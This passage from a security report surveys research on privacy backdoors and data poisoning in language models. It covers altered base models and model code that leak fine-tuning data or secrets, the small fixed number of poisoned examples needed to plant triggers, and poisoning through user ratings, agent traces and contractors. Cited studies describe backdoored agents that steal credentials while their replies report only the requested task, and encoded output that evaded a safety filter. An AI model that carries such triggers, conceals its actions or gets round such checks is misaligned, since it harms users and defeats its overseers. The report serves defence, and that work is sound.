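The headline figures are the best results, and obtaining them took a great many questions. The ideal setting used 200 answers for every training message, or a million in total. The realistic one used 2,000 answers for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words. The public word list also drew partly on the same collection as the general instructions, so guessing was probably easier than it would be with a company's unfamiliar data. The attacker receives many invented messages among the real ones, although a message that comes out repeatedly is more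 likely to be genuine.

A hundred thousand questions might go unnoticed on a service as busy as Intercom's but would be obvious on an internal tool with 50 users.

### Which defences worked

Zhang and colleagues tried several changes to the victim's training and deployment. The table shows results for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, trained on the general instructions. The match ratio is twice the length of the opening text shared by an answer and a real message, divided by their combined length, so an exact copy scores 100%.

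| Setting | Average match ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary base model | 13.4% |
| Altered base model, usual fine-tuning | 29.8% |
| Altered, fine-tuned with an adapter | 30.6% |
| Altered, weights stored at 8-bit precision | 30.2% |
| Altered, with added training to refuse harmful requests | 33.9% |
| Altered, users' messages left out of the loss | 5.2% |

Longer training worsened the leak because the model learned the private messages more thoroughly. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, nearly eliminated the leak. In a test on mathematics problems with a Llama model, the match ratio fell from 50.9% to about 1%. But the share of problems the model solved also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, depending on the amount of noise.

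Leaving users' messages out of the loss worked best and is a much simpler change. The model still reads each message during training but doesn't learn to predict it. Zhang and colleagues use this result to explain why the attack works, and conclude that no defence they tried was satisfactory. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for organisations that only need the model to learn the answers. However, the result comes from one model and one dataset, and the change doesn't protect private details in the answers, such as an account number that a support agent typed into a reply.

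An organisation could also look for the backdoor by writing its own request for the model to repeat its training data. When the secret instruction was an ordinary English request, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the messages, compared with 4.6% from an ordinary model. When the researchers instead used a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction, the English request recovered only 6.2%, while the secret phrase recovered 35.9%.

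An owner who has the weights can do better by making the model continue the opening of a user's message directly. The researchers did this to measure what their models had learned. This test should show how much private text the model can produce, even if the owner never finds the secret instruction.

### Preparing a model by unlearning

In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a model memorise more of the data it was later trained on through unlearning, which is normally used to make a model forget. They assume the attacker already has a list of candidate records or, for extraction, the opening of each text (the first fifth in most tests).

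A common way to reduce memorisation is to train a model on slightly altered copies of its examples, which encourages it to learn general patterns instead of exact wording. Rashid and colleagues reversed this. They made distorted copies of the target records and trained the base model to predict those copies badly, but limited this training so that the model still handled ordinary text well. When the victim later trained the model on the real records, it fitted them more closely than an unaltered model would have.

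Researchers fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 personal records. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best test for whether a record was in the training data detected 19.2% of training records when fine-tuning started from the ordinary base model and 61.6% when it started from the altered one. The next table shows how many of 500 texts the attacker completed correctly.

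| Model and training method | News, ordinary | News, altered | Personal records, ordinary | Personal records, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, full fine-tuning | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo, full fine-tuning | 79 | 120 | 42 | 103 |
| Llama-2, adapter | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-2, adapter on a 4-bit model | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Repeating personal records in the training data affected leakage more than altering the model did. The attacker recovered 402 of the 500 records when each appeared ten times, compared with 32 when each appeared once.

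Adapters greatly reduced extraction here but made almost no difference to Zhang's attack on the Qwen model, so an organisation can't rely on them as a general defence.

Rashid and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. On the news data, perplexity rose only from 16.0 to at most 16.3. On the Wikipedia and personal data, Llama-2's perplexity rose from 9.15 to about 11. The researchers describe the effect as negligible, but this second increase, of a fifth, isn't. Even so, a victim would probably notice it only by fine-tuning a clean copy of the model for comparison.

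### One unit, one example

The idea of a privacy backdoor, meaning a change to a base model that makes it leak later training data, goes back to several papers from 2024. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a single unit in a network can store a whole training example. Such a unit takes a list of numbers *x*, which represents the input, and computes

*h* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*),

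where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is one further number, called the bias. If the result is positive, a basic training step changes the weights by −*cx* and the bias by −*c*, where *c* depends on the error and the learning rate. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*, the example itself.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7) and *c* is 10. The weights change by −2 and −7, and the bias changes by −10. Dividing each weight change by the bias change gives 0.2 and 0.7, which is the input. The attacker chose the original weights and bias, so they can calculate these changes if they are given the final values.

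Feng and Tramèr designed units that respond to very few inputs and switch off after responding to the first, so that later examples don't mix with the stored one. The stored example then lasts through thousands of further training steps.

Attacks using altered base models recovered dozens of training examples from fine-tuned models that classify images and text, including some nearly perfect sentences. The alterations made the models less accurate, and in most cases the attacker needed the fine-tuned weights. An attacker who could only query the model could still establish with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data. Organisations that use differential privacy often choose weak settings because ordinary models leak much less than the mathematical limit allows. With an altered base model, the leakage came close to that limit.

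In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) studied membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They made small language models memorise a set of target records in advance. Fine-tuning then strengthened the memory of any target that was in the victim's data, while the others faded. In one test on personal records, the detection rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection also reached about 66% for records that the attacker had not targeted. Using adapters reduced the attack's success to 32.6%, and showing the attacker only the five most likely tokens reduced it to 44.8%.

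In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the single-unit idea to models that write text. They studied federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. In their attack, a dishonest coordinating server gave the organisations an altered adapter in which each training example changed a separate unit. The server recovered 59% to 79% of the examples with their meaning largely intact. The attack requires access to the combined changes to the weights, which someone who can only chat with the model doesn't have.

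### Code and adapters that come with the model

Many models need their own code to run, and the person who downloads the weights often runs that code too. The code has the same privileges as any other program the user starts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found around 45,000 repositories containing such code on five model-sharing sites.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that altered model code can be more dangerous than altered weights. During the victim's training, the paper's attack code looks for text that resembles a password or key and makes the model memorise each secret in a form the attacker can later request. The model's answer includes a check value, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model invented.

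In the main tests, the code attack recovered over 98% of the secrets that the researchers had planted in the training data and reduced the model's performance by at most 3%. Zhang and colleagues' altered-weights attack recovered none of them. A random key is rare in the data and does not follow a predictable opening, which makes it hard for a model to learn. The code attack's recovery rate on the smaller Llama model fell to 67% when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens instead of 0.37%.

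Training offline does not prevent this attack, because the secrets leak through the finished model. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and AI models missed the theft in 30 reviews of the code. Differential privacy stopped the attack, but hostile code could switch it off. An organisation is safer with a model that runs on standard, reviewed software, because the organisation can then refuse to run code from the download. Removing credentials from the data before training would also help, as it would have in the Cursor breach.

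Adapters are another weak point. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often check only briefly. According to *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), adapters typically come from individual developers, who have less reputation to lose than an established company.

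A check can also fail if it tests a different version of the model from the one in use. Many organisations quantise a model before using it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that behaved normally at full precision but changed the model's decisions after quantisation. That attack did not leak data, but a check for leaks could fail in the same way if it tested only the full-precision model.

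### How likely the attack is

None of these studies reports a case outside research in which someone altered a base model's weights to steal later training data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim would have little reason to suspect the base model. Attackers have used public model-sharing sites for simpler attacks. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious model files found there that ran code as soon as someone loaded them. Safer file formats and scanners now address that problem, but they do not examine behaviour stored in the weights.

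The attacker has to persuade an organisation to choose the altered model, then find the resulting service and get enough access to query it. Finding the service may be fairly easy, because companies often name their base model. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models to give a distinctive reply to a particular input, so that an attacker could recognise them. After fine-tuning, one model still gave that reply 99% of the time and another 81%.

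An altered model is probably more likely to come from an unknown account offering an "improved" copy of a popular model than from a well-known model maker, because the account risks very little and the maker would risk its whole business. Siddiq and colleagues also consider hijacked accounts of trusted publishers and files altered during download. For most criminals, stealing the training files is still simpler, as the intruders at Fireworks showed. An altered model makes more sense for an attacker who wants data from many organisations and can wait for it.

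### What signatures and private serving can do

A digital signature can show that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it. With Sigstore, a signing system described in *Sentry* (2025), the publisher also proves its identity through an online login, and a public log records the signature. Checking the signature would expose most altered copies and files changed during download. It would not expose a model that a dishonest publisher altered before signing, because the signature would be valid. It may also fail if an intruder takes over the publisher's signing account.

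In practice, the checks are incomplete. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures on download is still a manual step. Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that this lets attackers alter the templates and other files that accompany the weights. Because altered code can also do harm, a signature should cover the entire release.

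Quantised copies create another gap because people often run them instead of the signed file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). None had enough detail about how the publisher made the files for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. An organisation can avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and quantising it itself.

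Restricting a model to an organisation's own staff removes the access that most of these attacks need. That protection ends if the organisation later connects the model to a public product or if someone steals the weights. Publishing the fine-tuned weights would give the kind of attacker Feng and Tramèr describe everything needed for the attack.

A public service can't shut out strangers, but it can limit how many questions each account asks and watch for thousands of similar requests. It can also compare answers with the training data and block any that copy long passages word for word. That would stop the plain text that Zhang's attack produces, but it would miss encoded text, which Li and colleagues used to get 94% of their stolen output past a safety filter.

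## How few poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker who can't persuade an organisation to download an altered model may still be able to slip examples into its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor during a model's initial training, and that a few dozen examples can do it during fine-tuning. In both cases, adding more clean data made little difference.

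### 250 documents at every model size

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains that earlier work assumed an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage would be an impractical number of documents.

To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, but some of the smaller models got half or twice that, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

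To measure whether the backdoor worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is very high for random text, and a rise of 50 meant visibly worse writing. With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

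The effect varied in strength. With 250 documents, charts published by Anthropic show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the other three. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

Larger models get more clean data but may also learn more from each example, so comparing model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. The runs that varied the data for a single model size test that effect more directly. In the smallest model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

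Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German. They used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

Few organisations train a model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to most of them. The main ones used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests. The aim was to make it comply with these requests whenever they contained the trigger.

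Each training set had three parts. A set of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones, for instance, contained 50 harmful questions with the trigger, each paired with a harmful answer, 50 harmful questions without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and 9,900 ordinary questions and answers. The researchers shuffled the examples and made one pass over the data. They repeated each experiment five times and took the median.

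They also fitted a formula to the success rates:

*s* = 0.86 ÷ *n*ᵏ, where *k* = 0.86ᵖ.

Here *s* is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model obeys, *n* is the total number of training examples and *p* is the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives these success rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
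| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data dilutes the poison a little when there are only 10 or 20 poisoned examples, but hardly at all when there are 50. To reach 75%, an attacker needs about 26 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 29 in a set of 100,000. The formula's average error was under one percentage point, although the researchers warn that other formulas could fit a similar range of data.

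The table applies to shuffled data, and the order made a large difference. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean ones that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 were enough to plant a backdoor but 20 were not, even though 20 were enough at the start of training. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the clean training moved the weights to a state in which the behaviour is harder to learn.

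Poisoned examples placed at the end of training also failed when the learning rate fell steadily during the run, because the last examples then barely changed the weights. Shuffling the training data, which is common practice, gave the attacker the best results.

The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it obeyed harmful requests. The researchers could not tell why, since OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. For the switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 90 to 20 in sets of 1,000.

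### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a support model decides on refunds by computing one score,

*s* = *ax* + *bz*,

where *x* describes the complaint, *z* is 1 if the email contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* and *b* are weights. A high score means approval. A basic training step changes *b* by −*ηez*, where *η* is the learning rate and *e* is the error on that email. For every clean email *z* is 0, so *b* does not change. A million clean emails leave it exactly where it was, while each poisoned email, which pairs the trigger with an approval, pushes it up.

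The poisoned emails also change *a*, which would make the model approve too many ordinary refunds. But the clean emails link the same kinds of complaint to the correct decision, so training on them counteracts this change. Training therefore corrects the errors people would notice on ordinary requests but leaves the trigger's effect in place.

In a real model, no weight is used only for the trigger, so training on clean data can accidentally weaken a backdoor by adjusting shared weights. But nothing in the clean data directly contradicts the planted rule. A larger training set also doesn't reduce the effect of each poisoned example on the weights, because training software processes examples in small batches. The Llama experiments used batches of 32, so a single poisoned example makes up 1/32 of its batch whether the whole set holds 10,000 examples or a million.

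Clean examples can even help the attacker, because they teach the model when to behave normally. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times, trying to make an agent steal the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The model learned to do this in 63 runs. In 36 of those runs, the training data contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of the 36 resulting models stole credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. In the other 27 runs, poisoned examples were in the majority, and only 7 models stayed within that 2%. The other 20 would have been much easier to catch.

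*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why a small share of poisoned data can be enough. The paper solves a very simple classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger must be (*α*) as the poisoned share of the data (*π*) shrinks. If the classifier uses only fixed features of its input, *α* grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, *α* grows in proportion to *π*^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to *π*², which is tiny when *π* is small.

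Modern networks do learn their own features, and experiments on small image datasets showed the same gap. However, the poisoned share of the training data still matters in the theory, so the theory explains why backdoors need few poisoned examples but not why the number needed in language models is nearly constant.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

The trigger in the Llama experiments was a three-word phrase. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can combine in 125 trillion ways, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase has practically no chance of typing it.

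Souly and colleagues tested a Llama model picked at random from those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It obeyed 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of those without it. With a similar-looking phrase instead of the trigger, it behaved properly 93% of the time. It scored 75% on a set of 100 school science questions, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned in the same way without poison, so a company choosing between the two by that score would have picked the one with the backdoor. The original model scored 95%, so the fine-tuning data was poor for this purpose.

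An agent's own account of its work is no better as a test. The models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained almost always did the requested task while also carrying out the theft, but their replies to the user described only the task. The researchers had inserted the theft into ordinary conversations without changing the replies, and the models learned to leave it out of their own replies without being rewarded for doing so.

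### Count against share

The same 250 poisoned examples can look serious or negligible depending on the size of the set:

| Training examples | Share that 250 represent | Bad examples a 1% limit allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 |

A company that tolerates 1% bad data would reject the first set and accept the other two. Even in the smallest set, that limit would allow 100 poisoned examples, twice as many as the Llama backdoor needed. A percentage limit is reasonable for accidental errors, such as mislabelled emails, because they push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. Poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, so a limit meant to stop them has to be a fixed number of examples, however large the dataset gets.

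Spot checks also become less likely to catch a fixed number of poisoned examples as the dataset grows. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will see about 25 of them. If 250 of a million are poisoned, the same reviewer has only a 22% chance of seeing even one, and would have to read about 12,000 examples to raise that chance to 95%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the example as poisoned.

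Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it doesn't support any particular number as the threshold. In the credential-theft experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful only if it worked at least 90% of the time. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same final loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

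That is at least 15 times as many examples as the Llama backdoor needed. The behaviour was more complicated, since the agent had to add a correctly formed command to its normal work. The trigger was also harder to learn than a strange phrase, because prompts containing it differed from the clean ones only in the year. So 250 is neither a safe limit nor a universal threshold, and an organisation can't calculate the right figure without knowing what the attacker wants.

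For some kinds of poisoning, the share of poisoned examples does matter. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned data meant to make the Gemma 3 model mention a chosen subject. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. This poisoning appears to change how the model behaves in general, rather than only when a trigger is present. If so, the clean examples would directly counteract it.

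### Poisoned answers with nothing harmful in them

The harmful answers in the Llama experiments would be fairly easy to spot in a training file. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor without any harmful answers in the data, by pairing unsafe questions containing a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure". After about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights almost always began with "Sure" when the prompt contained the trigger, and usually went on to give the harmful answer. For the smaller model, the attack worked about 80% of the time with the trigger and under 15% without it. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

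GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to write "Sure" just as reliably but wrote nothing after it. The poison seems to unlock behaviour the model can already produce, so the result depends on how thoroughly its maker trained it to refuse. A filter for harmful answers would not flag this data, although a person might be suspicious of many different questions with the same one-word answer.

### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

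Clean training often weakens a backdoor, but the results vary too much for an organisation to rely on it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from training that directly contradicts the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same approach brought it close to zero in the model with 6.9 billion weights. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could choose examples that contradicted it.

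Continuing that larger model's original training with ordinary, clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites older experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which a backdoor with a short trigger nearly vanished after one round of safety training, while one with a longer trigger survived several.

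Recent studies of agents show how much can remain. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with three coding models whose backdoors worked every time. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of software work and followed this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results:

| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
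| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. A 7% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, because the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 52%. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who prepares the model for later training can keep far more of the backdoor. With this preparation, 74% of attacks on the model with 7 billion weights still worked after fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning.

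This attack was less well hidden than the others in one respect, because it made the largest model worse at coding. The model solved 33.7% of a standard set of coding tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, a drop that anyone who compared it with the original would have noticed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from a model's first training to a finished agent. They poisoned 0.1% of a text collection of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models on clean examples, on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable results, in that order. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the agent with 4 billion weights ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests.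 A rarer trigger hidden in surrounding text worked on 10.5%. Standard benchmarks showed no loss of ability.

This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one, as a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rarer trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run. A small number of documents can therefore have a slight effect that survives the whole process, but the study doesn't show that 250 documents could reliably take control of a finished agent.

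Larger models kept more of this backdoor. Its success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a planted preference between two named things. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. One likely reason for the difference is that a preference can affect ordinary answers, where clean training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears.

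A defender can also train against a backdoor without knowing what it is. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took an agent with 8 billion weights that already had a backdoor, planted a second, known one, and then trained the second away, hoping to remove the first too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated almost all of the first backdoors that remained.

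This is promising, but it worked less well when a model contained several backdoors. The researchers also found internal signs that one cleaned model still recognised the old trigger, even though it no longer acted on it.

### Larger models and access to the data

The largest model in the original study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

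Fine-tuning results from 2026 give little reason to think that larger models are safer. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights, using poison that affected only particular tasks. Ten poisoned examples (1% of the training set) succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and the success rate had no consistent link to model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a model with 1.5 billion.

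All these experiments place the poison directly in the training set. A real attacker first has to get it past sampling, filters and the removal of duplicates. If a company trains on a random tenth of its support emails, an attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples must send about 500, and they must differ enough not to be removed as duplicates. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned examples into the training data is the main obstacle, and that knowing the exact number needed doesn't help an attacker much. That argument is fair for text from the public web, where the attacker can't be sure which pages a developer will use. It is less reassuring for a company that trains on what its customers, contractors and users write, because those people can already add text to the data it draws on.

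## Poison that arrives through user feedback, agent logs, contractors and staff

Researchers have planted bad behaviour in models through user ratings, agent logs and the kind of data a supplier might sell. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, disrupted model training. Harmful examples can also enter the training data by accident, and training on them can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject they cover.

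### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some developers train on the results. The user controls only the question and the rating, while the model writes the answer, so this looks safer than training on text that users write. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could still change the answers a model gives everyone.

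In one attack, a user words a request so that the model picks at random between a true statement and a false one. The user upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. After the developer next trains the model on these ratings, it is more likely to produce the false statement, even in answer to ordinary questions unlike the attacker's request.

A simple model shows why the random choice helps. Suppose the false statement appears with probability *p*. A thumbs-up strengthens it by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, since little is left to gain once the model nearly always says it. The user can give that thumbs-up only when the statement appears, so the average effect per request is proportional to

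*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so an even choice makes each request about 25 times as effective. The study's training method is more complicated, but Hillel and colleagues aimed for an even choice for the same reason. They also tried such requests on GPT-5 without training it, and it gave the false statement 43% of the time.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each standard run had 2,000 ratings, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. One false claim was that an invented animal exists. Given a choice between the true and false statements, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's requests also included the question that later users would ask. Scores on a general knowledge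 test hardly changed.

The researchers also planted false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code that didn't check whether it had reached the genuine server. The model chose the false news 81% of the time, up from 34%. It still chose the false news 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share.

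The effect on open questions, which are closer to normal use, depended on the attacker's goal. The model wrote the insecure code in 60% of open programming tasks. But the invented animal and the false news hardly ever appeared in open answers in runs with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, poisoned content appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to override its knowledge with a new claim. If so, companies have more reason to worry about insecure code than about invented facts.

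The attack was also much weaker with a second training method, which learns from pairs of answers. The reported effect was 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on the open-ended ones. These figures don't support the paper's description of the effect as comparable to the main results.

The study did not test a commercial service, which might limit how many ratings it accepts from one account or discard strange requests. Those measures would make the attack harder on a service with millions of users. An internal assistant may be more exposed because, if it collects only 300 ratings a month, one determined employee could supply most of them.

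### Logs of an agent's work

Companies often have a large model carry out tasks as an agent, then train a smaller, cheaper model on the records of its actions, called traces. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that an outsider can poison this process without touching the dataset. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the agent uses, and hides an instruction there to send private information to an outside server. If the agent follows the instruction, the trace records the theft as one more step in a normal task, and the smaller model learns to repeat it.

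The researchers tested this on a simulated shop's customer-service tools and on a set of test websites. They compared how often the hidden instruction worked on the smaller model before and after it trained on the traces:

| Setting | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Success before training | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop tools | 4,000 | 200 | 17% | 100% |
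| Websites | 54,000 | 1,242 | 41% | 92% |

The instruction sometimes worked as an ordinary prompt injection before training, and training made it far more reliable. The attacker still has to get the trained agent to read the same text, but that may be easy if the agent returns to the same page or tool.

The company would probably be pleased with the poisoned model, which completed 44% of the shop tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. It improved because the poisoned traces also showed how to do the tasks, so keeping only successful traces is a poor defence. In the website test, the poisoned traces had already passed two automatic quality checks, and Boisvert and colleagues found that screening models designed to spot harmful content also missed many of them.

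Rewarding good results did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored shop agent on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on finishing the task, so also leaking the customer's details would not have reduced it.

These experiments used fairly small models and public test environments, and the large models that collected the traces were older open models. A newer model that ignores more hidden instructions would produce fewer poisoned traces, though the shop experiment needed only 200.

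### Contractors and bought data

A data supplier has more control than the owner of a web page, because the supplier writes the whole example. Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who poses as a data provider and sells poisoned traces. In the shop setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced a backdoor that worked about 1% of the time, but 100 produced one that worked 97% of the time. In the website setting, the backdoor did not appear until there were 225 poisoned examples, and it worked 99% of the time at 454.

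This experiment does not document a real supplier who sold poisoned data. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft also treat the supply of training data as a security problem, and discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to coding agents running malicious code.

Contractors who label data or write model answers have similar power over a smaller part of the set. A contractor who writes 2% of a set of 10,000 examples supplies 200 of them, several times as many as were used to plant a backdoor in Llama. Many companies buy this work through an agency, so they may not know who wrote a particular answer.

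### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed a doctoral student interning on its commercial technology team. The company confirmed this on 19 October, after rumours spread online. Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that the intern used malicious code to disrupt the training of one of the company's models. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but not its online services.

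The size of the damage is unclear. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance rejected as exaggerated a rumour that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance gave no figure of its own. The headline of a Fortune story by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, puts the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance's denial makes such figures doubtful.

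None of these accounts reports that the intern altered training data or taught a model a particular behaviour, though news stories often describe the incident as an attack on an AI model, which makes it sound like poisoning. Poisoning differs from this kind of sabotage, which makes training fail or waste time, because a poisoner needs training to succeed so that the company puts the model to use.

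The case is still relevant because a person who can change training code can often change the data or the scoring too. An insider who did that would also be harder to catch than one who made runs fail repeatedly, because engineers have little reason to investigate a run that finishes on time with good test scores.

### Harmful data with no attacker

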